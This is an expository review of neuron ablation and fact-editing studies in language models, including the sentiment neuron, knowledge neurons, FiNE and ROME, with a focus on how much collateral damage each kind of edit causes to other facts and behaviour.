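The best-known single unit in a language model is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte at a time and carried a vector of 4,096 entries from each byte to the next. The sentiment neuron is one of these entries, not an MLP neuron. It also differs somewhat from a coordinate of a transformer's residual stream, because the network updates each entry through that entry's own gates. Radford and colleagues suggested that this may encourage features to line up with single entries.

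A simple threshold on this one entry classified film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 entries. Radford and colleagues also made the model write positive or negative reviews by fixing the entry at 1 or −1 during generation, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. They did not ablate the entry or measure whether fixing its value changed anything besides sentiment.

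In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) then tested how much a sentiment classifier depends on the neuron. Using the original model's weights, they trained classifiers on all the entries, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Reviews | All entries | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron alone |
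|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 entries, and most of these sets did better on the Stanford reviews than the sentiment neuron alone. Evidently the other entries together hold nearly as much information about sentiment as the neuron does, although Radford and colleagues had suggested that the neuron held almost all of the model's information about it.

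This is a weaker test than ablating the neuron inside the model, because Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal. Suppose the sentiment direction has an entry of 0.9 for this neuron. Zeroing the neuron would reduce a fixed reading of the feature to 19% of its strength, since 0.9² is 0.81. A classifier trained afterwards can multiply the remainder by about five, and will lose little accuracy unless other features obscure what is left. The language model's later computation cannot adjust this way. Donnelly and Roegiest left the language model untouched and tested only sentiment, so their results don't measure damage outside the target.

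They also retrained the classifier with each entry removed in turn. The best result, 92.15% on the Stanford reviews, came from removing an entry that was barely better than chance by itself. This is only 0.39 points above the full classifier and is the best of thousands of attempts, so it could be due to luck rather than to some neurons interfering with sentiment.

### Phrase neurons and context neurons

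Ablating an early neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases should cause the broadest damage, and ablating a context neuron should cause the narrowest. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect any of 21 compound words, such as "prime factors". They tested each neuron on the compound word and on phrases that shared only one of its words, and many neurons seemed to be almost perfect detectors. Only tests on a wider range of text revealed that these neurons also responded to other phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to the beginning of "International Covenant".

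Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses can hide this variety. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". An experimenter who saw only those 20 examples might call it a German neuron and not think to test "prime factors" after removing it. Gurnee and colleagues showed that unrelated phrases share neurons, but they reported no ablations of the phrase neurons, so their evidence doesn't show how much harm removing one would do.

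The paper ablated context neurons by fixing one neuron at zero for every token, then measured the change in the model's loss on text from the neuron's own context and on other text. In the model with 70 million parameters, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The loss on text from other contexts barely changed, though the paper shows these changes only in plots. This direct measurement of effects outside the target context shows that ablating a single neuron can be quite specific.

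The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288). Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with the same work being spread across more neurons in a larger model. A small effect in a large model is weak evidence that a neuron does little, since several neurons may respond to the same context.

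The averages over other contexts could still hide damage to rare features. The French neuron, for instance, also responds to French names in non-French text. Ablating it might make those names harder to predict, but they are too rare to have much effect on the average loss.

A neuron's label may also be wrong, in which case some of the apparent collateral damage is damage to the neuron's main function. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95, but more than half of its activations were on section headings. Another neuron seemed to detect ice hockey players but responded to Canadian things in general. If someone ablated it to remove knowledge of hockey and the model got worse at Canadian geography, that would be collateral damage by the usual definition, but it would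 not be evidence of superposition.

A third group of neurons responded to facts about people, such as their gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that either an earlier part of the model had already computed the fact or other neurons carried the same information. They did not report whether these ablations affected anything else.

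### Selectivity and causal effect

A neuron can respond reliably to a property without being a good place to change how the model handles that property. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) tested this with unusually thorough controls in SARMAE, a vision model that learned to fill in hidden patches of radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that arises when echoes from many small objects interfere. SARMAE's encoder has 12 MLPs with 3,072 neurons each. Singh and Krishna used artificial scenes, so they knew what each scene looked like without speckle and could measure how well the model's reconstruction correlated with the speckle-free version.

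They identified 38 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, 36 of which remained selective when parts of the image were hidden. They then ran the model on a noisy image but gave these 36 neurons the activations they had on the clean version. This should have improved the reconstruction if the neurons were responsible for the damage from speckle, but it made the result slightly worse. The recovery was −2.5%, where 100% would mean undoing all the damage.

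A different set of 64 neurons, all in the first MLP, recovered 44.1%, while three random sets of the same size recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. Singh and Krishna chose the 64 by estimating how much each neuron's change would affect the reconstruction, then tested them on new scenes. These neurons seem to carry information about the scene, because inserting clean activations from the wrong scene made the reconstruction worse, even when the changes were the same size. The gain hardly depended on the 36 speckle-selective neurons, since holding them at their noisy values while restoring the 64 kept 96.5% of the improvement.

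These interventions act on groups, so they cannot show what any one neuron does. But the study did measure some damage outside the target, since the neurons that helped most with speckle also mattered on clean images. Replacing the 64 neurons' activations with their averages lowered the correlation on clean images by 0.042, while similar replacements in six control sets changed it by less than 0.002.

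Restoring clean activations requires a clean image, which is not available in practice. Singh and Krishna therefore trained correctors to predict the clean activations from the noisy ones. They also measured how much each corrector harmed clean images. For comparison, they smoothed the input with a box filter, which averages neighbouring pixels.

| Correction | Damage from speckle recovered | Correlation lost on clean images |
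|---|---|---|
| 38 speckle-selective neurons | −3.7% | 0.0006 |
| 64 neurons chosen by their effect | 20.6% | 0.0165 |
| All neurons in the first MLP | 44.4% | 0.0923 |
| Box filter on the input | 47.6% | 0.0094 |

Correcting the selective neurons caused almost no collateral damage because it had almost no effect at all. Correcting the 64 neurons was useful but did more harm to clean images. It lowered the correlation by about 0.0008 per point of recovery, compared with 0.0021 for correcting the whole MLP, so choosing neurons by their effect reduced the side effects. The box filter did better still, at 0.0002. The model is a vision model and speckle is a corruption of the input, so the result may not carry over to concepts in language models.

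Two other recent studies of language models also give reasons to doubt that selective units are the important ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) ablated hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) chosen for their role in syntax. This lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but ablating random hidden states lowered it by almost the same amount. Without this control, the drop would have looked like evidence that the chosen states were especially important. The test covered only grammar, and the study ablated hidden coordinates rather than MLP neurons.

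*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons selective for roles such as the agent (the one who performs an action) and then fine-tuned the models. Removing the agent neurons lowered the overall F1 score by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points in the two smallest models but raised it by 5.8 in the largest. The scores were very low to begin with, between 2.2% and 7.6%, and each result comes from a single run, so the gain could easily be noise. The overall score combines all roles, so it cannot separate damage to agents from damage to other roles.

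Collateral damage is clearer when the test leaves out the target task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons most critical for one task and replaced their activations while the model performed a different task. It took the replacement values from a run on an alternative version of the second task's input, to keep the activations realistic. It then compared the loss of accuracy on tasks from the same domain as the first with the loss on tasks from other domains. This comparison measures only damage outside the target, but it cannot assign that damage to a single neuron because the neurons were replaced as a group.

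### When one neuron's effect is too small to measure

For most neurons in a modern language model, the effect of ablating one may be too small to detect on ordinary test text. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 250,880 MLP neurons. He ablated neurons while the model processed its own written reasoning about school mathematics problems, and measured the change in loss on those tokens.

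The median change from ablating one neuron was 0.000024, smaller than the 0.0001 change from a disturbance the size of a rounding error. Mishra ranked the neurons by their effects on each of two separate halves of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.059. For groups of 100 neurons the correlation was 0.781, so the effects of groups that size were reproducible.

Mishra also ablated neurons in groups of 100 and compared each group's effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The two had opposite signs in 90% of the 50 groups, and he concluded that the effects of individual neurons cancel. That may be true, but most of the separate measurements were below the noise floor, so their sums may be unreliable. The sum was negative in all 50 groups, which could also happen if rounding pushed every measurement slightly in the same direction.

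Mishra measured only the reasoning tokens, so a neuron with no measurable effect in his test may still matter for other kinds of text. A French neuron, for example, would probably show no effect there. But if a model's loss on French text is about 2, the 0.2% increase that Gurnee and colleagues found in their largest model is 0.004, or 40 times Mishra's noise floor.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that losing certain rare units wrecks the whole model, so the median is a poor guide to the worst case. A test of a typical neuron has to use text containing the features that share it. The phrase neurons in Pythia would be good candidates, since Gurnee and colleagues have already listed many of the phrases that activate them.

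## Editing facts through knowledge neurons

Facts are convenient targets for neuron edits because researchers can check whether an edit worked with one prompt, and check what else it changed with prompts about other facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT base for the few neurons that express each fact, which they called knowledge neurons. They then tried to change or delete facts by editing those neurons.

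### How the method selects neurons

BERT predicts a missing word from the words around it, so Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then scored every MLP neuron (12 layers of 3,072) by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin". Let ā be the neuron's normal activation at the position of the blank, and let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when an experimenter sets that activation to a. The score is

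score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

In practice, they used a technique called integrated gradients: they raised the activation from zero to ā in 20 steps, measured the slope of P at each step, and multiplied the average slope by ā. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer falls when that neuron is set to zero. The score therefore measures a neuron's effect on one answer, and a neuron with a high score may also affect many other outputs.

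For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with more than a fifth of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so the researchers repeated the procedure on paraphrases, using an average of 8.63 templates per relation (such as "capital of" or "place of birth"). At first they kept only neurons that passed on at least 70% of the paraphrases, then adjusted this threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13. Because they tuned the filter to produce a number in this range, the result is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses to recall a fact.

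Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation alone instead of by their score, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92, so using the score gave neurons more specific to each fact.

A neuron can serve many facts even when any two facts share few neurons. The overlap of 0.09 is for one pair of facts, but the dataset contains 27,738 facts in 34 relations, so a typical fact can be paired with about 27,000 facts in other relations and 800 in its own. If the averages hold for all these pairs, one fact's neurons appear about 2,400 times among the knowledge neurons of other relations and about 1,000 times within the same relation, or around 800 times per neuron.

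The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), 0.019 on texts selected only for mentioning the subject, and −0.018 on random texts. Editing their output weights should therefore do little damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text, although an average near zero could hide strong activations on a few unrelated phrases, as with the phrase neurons in Pythia.

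### Suppressing, updating and erasing facts

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so zeroing would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%. Changing neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect (zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47%). Dai and colleagues did not report how zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons affected other facts.

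"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also measured the side effects of replacing one answer with another. It changed each neuron's output vector v to v − t + 8t′, where t and t′ are BERT's word embeddings for the old and new answers. To protect other facts, it first discarded any neuron linked to 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. A relation has about 800 facts on average, so a remaining neuron could still be linked to up to about 80 of them.

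The edit changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases and made the new answer the most likely one in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. The random edits still raised perplexity, by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on prompts with other relations. Writing a large vector into neurons that are active for unrelated reasons would be expected to have this effect. Dai and colleagues judged that editing the knowledge neurons had little negative effect on other facts. However, their averages did not separate facts that used the edited neurons, where any damage should be concentrated, from facts that did not.

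To erase a whole relation, they set to zero the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts. They skipped the 10% filter because they wanted neurons that served many of the relation's facts.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
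| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The erasures clearly affected their targets more than other relations, but in some cases there was little to erase. A perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of only about 0.07% before the erasure. For citizenship, the typical probability was higher, and the erasure only lowered it from about 3.6% to 2.6%.

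The damage also looks larger when added up across relations. The average prompt from another relation lost between 1/67 (place of birth) and 1/8 (citizenship) as much log-probability as the target. If the 33 other relations count equally, their combined loss was about half the target's loss for place of birth, but about four times the target's loss for citizenship. The published averages don't show whether this loss was spread evenly or fell mostly on related relations, and they don't include a comparison with erasing 20 random neurons.

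All these tests used prompts about facts, so they would not have detected damage to BERT's handling of grammar or ordinary text. The edited neurons were mostly in BERT's top layers, where the same search also finds neurons for grammar.

### Neurons for singular and plural

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the search to agreement between determiners and nouns in BERT. Their prompts came from 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The search selected one neuron for every tested noun with "these" or "those", and another in 93% of the cases with "this" and 75% of the cases with "that". It selected neither neuron in cases of the opposite grammatical number.

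Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words generally, including words that Niu and colleagues had not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It raised the probability of most singular words and had little effect on neutral ones. It also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural, since it can be used in phrases such as "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, Niu and colleagues argue that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

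If the aim was to remove grammatical number, the effect on "scattered" is collateral damage. It isn't good evidence of superposition, because a single feature, roughly "words that usually come before plural nouns", would explain it. The neuron would then be mislabelled, like the supposed hockey neuron in Pythia. A neuron may also respond to one word form in all its senses, which *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns can be mistaken for a response to several concepts.

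Despite the clear shifts in probability, zeroing the neurons rarely changed which word BERT preferred. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the worst-affected of four sets of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on the other three. The method is not much more reliable for editing facts. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model (T5-XL or GPT-J) and the dataset.

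### Shared neurons, or a fact stored elsewhere?

These results could mean that the edited neurons are shared, so editing them disturbs other things. They could also mean that most of the computation behind the answer happens outside those neurons, so editing them has little effect. Niu and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They describe the neurons as places where information is concentrated, but hold that the rest of the model determines the final answer. Their case is strong for BERT, where suppressing the knowledge neurons left the correct answer with about 71% of its original probability.

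More recent work on other kinds of edit also suggests that a fact can survive outside the edited weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the original facts remained encoded after edits with ROME and MEMIT, which edit along directions instead of through single neurons. Switching off a small set of weights, chosen using a few edits, restored the original answers for other edited facts. In models that handle both images and text, *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) reports that knowledge of the same entity can sit in separate pathways, so an edit may fail when a query contains only the image or only the text.

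The two interpretations are compatible, however, because the "rest of the model" includes any other neurons that carry the fact. If a fact were spread evenly over 100 neurons, and each neuron also carried dozens of other features, editing four of them would change only 4% of the fact while also disturbing many other features. It would be more informative to suppress more and more neurons and compare how quickly the target fact and the other facts deteriorate.

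### Neurons for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 (2023) for neurons that respond to a relation, such as "company CEO", whatever company the prompt names. For each of 12 relations, they ranked neurons by how well each neuron's average output separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and took the top 3,000. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts with new subjects.

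They defined neurons more broadly than usual, counting every output of the three weight matrices in each MLP, which gives 835,584 units in the 7B model. An MLP neuron in the usual sense is counted twice, because Llama computes its activation from two linear projections of the residual stream. About 16% of the units are coordinates of the MLP's output vector, not neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence about mixed groups of units, although most of the candidates belonged to individual neurons.

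Zeroing a relation's 3,000 units clearly lowered accuracy on most relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. The sets for "person's father" and "person's mother" shared 2,053 units, though many of the same people appeared in both sets of prompts. Those for "occupation" and "sport position" shared 297, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Yet Liu and colleagues found that zeroing one relation's set did not necessarily do much harm to another relation, even when the two sets overlapped heavily.

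Zeroing the units for a person's sport hurt answers about their position in that sport, but the reverse was not true, perhaps because the model has to identify the sport before it can name the position. Such a dependency could cause damage without superposition. Less obviously, zeroing the units for the relation between stars and constellations affected answers about which continent a landmark is on, in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve an abstract idea of location. Superposition would also explain the link, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

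Zeroing the units for one relation sometimes improved answers about another. In the 7B model, answers about people's mothers improved when Liu and colleagues zeroed the units for any of five other relations. They call this neuron interference. The gains are consistent with the idea that shared neurons create false signals, which zeroing removes. But zeroing may also stop the model from producing a competing answer. For example, zeroing the units for a landmark's country helped the 7B model name its continent, perhaps because the model became less likely to give the country instead. The same intervention made the 13B model worse at naming the continent. With only 50 test facts, each answer changes the score by two percentage points, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

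Liu and colleagues varied the number of zeroed units from 10 to 50,000 in the 7B model. Average accuracy on other relations stayed stable up to about 3,000 or 10,000 units, but accuracy on some target relations fell much sooner. Zeroing just 50 units lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, which contradicts the extreme case in which every feature is spread evenly over a whole layer. Accuracy on occupations, however, was still about 20% after they zeroed 50,000 units. Zeroing the 50,000 units for company headquarters reduced accuracy on every relation almost to zero, so that set probably included units the model needs to produce any text.

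Facts also survived partial losses. Liu and colleagues identified 103 answers that the 7B model got right after losing a relation's top 1,000 units but wrong after losing the top 3,000. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, just 25 of these answers became wrong. The other 78 became wrong only when both groups were zeroed. This would be expected if many units support a fact and the answer changes only when their combined signal falls below a threshold. The same mechanism helps explain why suppressing four knowledge neurons so rarely flips an answer, although Llama 2 is a very different model from BERT.

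Facts that survived the loss of 3,000 units tended to appear more often in a large public collection of web text than facts that were lost. The difference was statistically significant for the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not for the 7B model (p = 0.11). If the pattern also holds for facts outside the target relation, collateral damage should fall mainly on obscure facts, which are the least likely to be in a test set.

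### Finer edits with FiNE

Later methods choose neurons differently and optimise the change instead of inserting a fixed vector. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiNE, which scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output vector favours the current answer. It selects the highest-scoring neurons for each token of the answer, about 20 per fact in GPT-J, then learns a separate addition to each neuron's output vector to make the new answer likely. The training objective penalises changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt and discourages the model from repeating the new answer. FiNE does not edit the last few layers, because changes there tend to damage the model's language.

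Pan and colleagues compared it with knowledge-neuron editing and with ROME, which makes a rank-one edit. The contrast follows a distinction in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) between treating each neuron as a separate key and treating the whole vector of activations as a single key, as ROME does.

The table gives the results on a set of counterfactual edits. "Other facts kept" is the share of answers about the same subject's other attributes that the edit left unchanged. For example, an edit to the next host city of the Olympic Games should not change the model's answer about how often they take place. "Other answers kept" covers relations with several correct answers and measures whether the model retains the original ones.

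| Model | Method | Edit success | Other facts kept | Other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Knowledge neurons | 18.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8% | 84.2% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Knowledge neurons | 21.3% | 73.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 98.7% | 49.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | FiNE | 99.9% | 92.6% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Knowledge neurons | 17.1% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
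| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.4% | 41.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | FiNE | 100.0% | 90.5% | 63.0% |

Knowledge-neuron editing changed 17% to 26% of the answers about the subject's other attributes, and it scored slightly lower on edit success than the unedited models, which scored between 21.5% and 27.0%. The edits therefore caused collateral damage with no benefit, at least with this implementation on models much larger than BERT. Pan and colleagues treat the locality scores for knowledge neurons as invalid because an edit that does nothing would score 100%, but these edits did change answers.

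The benchmark on which FiNE beats ROME covers only part of the damage an edit can do, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the calculation that an edit along a direction does less damage than an edit through neurons. Only 0.9% of the benchmark's locality prompts are about a different subject. The rest ask about the same subject's other attributes, which is where ROME's edits should go wrong, because they depend heavily on the subject. FiNE picks neurons that promote the old answer, so its edits should instead go wrong for other subjects with that answer. When Pan and colleagues changed the actress Pooja Hegde's citizenship from India to Terengganu, the top neurons in GPT-J favoured words such as "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Those neurons are presumably active for many other Indian people and places, which the benchmark hardly covers.

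FiNE also made models repeat themselves more, which locality scores don't measure. Its edited models had a fluency score (based on the variety of word sequences) of 542 to 567, compared with 577 to 600 for ROME and 583 to 612 for the unedited models. When Pan and colleagues allowed edits to the last layers too, fluency dropped to between 408 and 451, and the share of other facts kept fell by 6 to 17 points. The amount of damage therefore depends on the layers edited. It also depends on the number of neurons. In Llama 2, selecting more neurons per token tended to lower locality slightly, but the edit carried over better to related questions.

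Locality scores also depend strongly on the dataset. Because one neuron may hold several facts, the method in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) updates a larger group covering about 1% of the model's parameters. In Llama 2 7B Chat, its locality was 76.85% on one dataset, compared with 27.14% for ROME, but 37.58% on another, compared with 66.2% for ROME.

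Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE on random neurons. Edits still succeeded 85.6% of the time in GPT-J, 98.9% in Llama 2 and 100% in Llama 3, and the models kept 84% to 89% of other facts. Editing random neurons had never worked for Dai and colleagues, but their method wrote in a fixed vector, whereas FiNE's optimiser can find a change that produces the new answer using almost any set of active neurons. The selected neurons did help edits generalise. When the prompt used another name for the subject, edits succeeded about 90% of the time with selected neurons and 61% to 79% with random ones. Even so, an edit that succeeds and leaves most other facts intact is weak evidence that the chosen neurons stored the fact.

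## Editing facts along a direction in the same weights

A neuron's output vector is one column of the matrix W that maps the MLP's activations to its output. (GPT-2's code stores the transpose of W, so there it is a row.) Knowledge-neuron editing changes a few of these vectors. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), changes the whole matrix at once. Since both methods edit the same weights, we can ask what an editor gains by using a pattern of activations instead of individual neurons.

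### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. A fact's key, k, is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject (such as the end of "Eiffel Tower"), and its value is the output Wk. Meng and colleagues chose the last subject token after an experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject's tokens to obscure the subject, then restored parts of the model's internal state to see which ones brought back the correct answer. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

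To make an edit, ROME averages the key over several short contexts, then uses gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". Finally, ROME changes W so that k produces v*. For any activations a, the output shifts by (u · a)δ, where

δ = v* − Wk and u = C⁻¹k / (k · C⁻¹k)

The matrix C is the average of aaᵀ over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so it records how active the neurons usually are and which ones are active together. The edited key receives the full shift, because u · k = 1. Many other vectors u would satisfy this condition, but ROME's minimises the average squared shift on ordinary text.

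A rank-one edit such as ROME's changes only one neuron when u lies along that neuron's axis. If neuron j were the only active neuron in the key, and C were diagonal, ROME would add δ/kⱼ to that neuron's output vector. Dai and colleagues add the same vector to the output vector of every neuron they select, so within one layer their edit is also rank-one, and its u has equal entries for the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere.

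Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose that one fact has the key (2, 1), another has the key (1, 2), and ordinary text produces these two patterns equally often. An editor who wants to shift the first fact's output by δ has three options:

| Edit | u | Shift for the first fact | Shift for the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the first neuron | (½, 0) | δ | ½δ |
| Through the second neuron | (0, 1) | δ | 2δ |
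| ROME | (⅔, −⅓) | δ | none |

Both neurons respond to both facts, so editing either one alone disturbs the second fact. ROME avoids this by giving the second neuron a negative weight.

ROME cannot separate facts about the same subject in this way. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the key and the shift at the end of "Eiffel Tower" are the same whether the sentence goes on to the tower's city or its height. This probably explains ROME's poor results on the subject's other attributes in the comparison by Pan and colleagues. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the racing game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, and the model then described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. A key that does not depend on the question is enough to cause such damage, even without superposition.

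### Knowledge neurons and ROME on CounterFact

To compare editing methods, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if it makes the new answer more probable than the original. Each statement comes with two paraphrases and about ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as other physicists. The results for GPT-2 XL are averages over 7,500 edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

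| | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Neighbourhood score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 626.6 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 570.4 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 621.9 |

Knowledge-neuron editing raised edit success by 6.5 points and lowered the neighbourhood score by 5.2, while ROME raised success by 77.8 and lowered the score by 2.7. Per point of success, the neuron edits did over 20 times as much damage to neighbouring facts as ROME. They also made the model's text noticeably more repetitive.

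The calculation for superposed features predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison is not a clean test of that prediction because the two methods differ in δ as well as in u. ROME, like FiNE, optimises the vector it writes, while knowledge-neuron editing inserts a fixed one. ROME and knowledge-neuron editing also locate the fact at different places in the prompt. A fair test would use the same δ at the same layer for both and vary only u.

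ROME's fluency score may also overstate how fluent its text is. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with that of a model trained on the same facts through constrained fine-tuning (ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight can change). They tended to find ROME's text less fluent, although the automatic scores were almost identical.

The measured damage from an edit depends on which other subjects are tested. An older benchmark, zsRE, checks each edit against one randomly chosen fact. On that test, unconstrained fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the random facts only slightly, from 24.2% for the unedited model to 23.2%. On CounterFact, the same method cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that random facts are not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect subjects that the model represents similarly to the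 edited one.

The formula for the shift leads to the same conclusion. A neighbour's key resembles the edited key, so u · a may be large. In GPT-2 XL, which has 6,400 neurons in each MLP, a key in a random direction would typically receive only about 1.3% of the intended shift. Damage to neighbours is ambiguous evidence of superposition, however, because two physicists share real features, and an edit that acts on a shared feature will affect both even if every feature has its own orthogonal direction. The damage peculiar to superposition is the small shift to many unrelated facts, which should become visible only when many edits add up.

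### How repeated edits add up

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens to a fact when someone makes many ROME edits elsewhere. Edit number i changes the output for any key k by (uᵢ · k)δᵢ. The matrix acts linearly, so these changes simply add up, and after n edits the output for k has moved by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

where pᵢ = uᵢ · k is the overlap between the edited key kᵢ and the key k. Substituting ROME's formula for u gives

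pᵢ = (kᵢ · C⁻¹k) / (kᵢ · C⁻¹kᵢ)

The overlap is easier to interpret after whitening, which multiplies every key by C^(−1/2). This stretches some directions and shrinks others so that keys from ordinary text are spread equally in all directions. The overlap is then the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited fact's whitened key. It is 1 if the keys are identical and 0 if the whitened keys are at right angles, in which case the edit has no effect on the other fact.

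The same sum applies to a fact that an editor has already changed, except that it includes only the edits made after that change. The oldest edits therefore accumulate the most interference.

If the two-neuron layer also stores a third, rare fact with the key (1.5, 1.5), halfway between the other two keys, that key has an overlap of ½ with each of them. If an editor changes the first fact by δ₁ and the second by δ₂, neither edit disturbs the other, but the third fact's output moves by ½δ₁ + ½δ₂. If both edits add the same vector, the third fact's output also changes by exactly that vector. A two-neuron layer can have only two keys at right angles to each other, so no choice of key would have protected the third fact from both edits.

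In a wide layer the overlaps are much smaller, and the damage depends on whether they cancel. Suppose the typical overlap is 0.02. If every edit pushed an unrelated fact in the same direction, 50 edits would move it as far as a deliberate edit. If the pushes had random signs, the total would grow with the square root of the number of edits, and moving the fact that far would take about 2,500 edits. Hu and colleagues expect the interference to grow linearly, but they also found that the overlaps average about zero, which suggests slower growth unless the edits share a common direction.

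In eleven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of the measured overlaps between 128 CounterFact facts were close to zero in every layer, but a few were large. Within each family, the larger models had overlaps more tightly concentrated around zero. For example, the 20th-highest overlap in the first layer was 0.61 in GPT-2 small and 0.07 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Larger models should therefore tolerate more edits, other things being equal.

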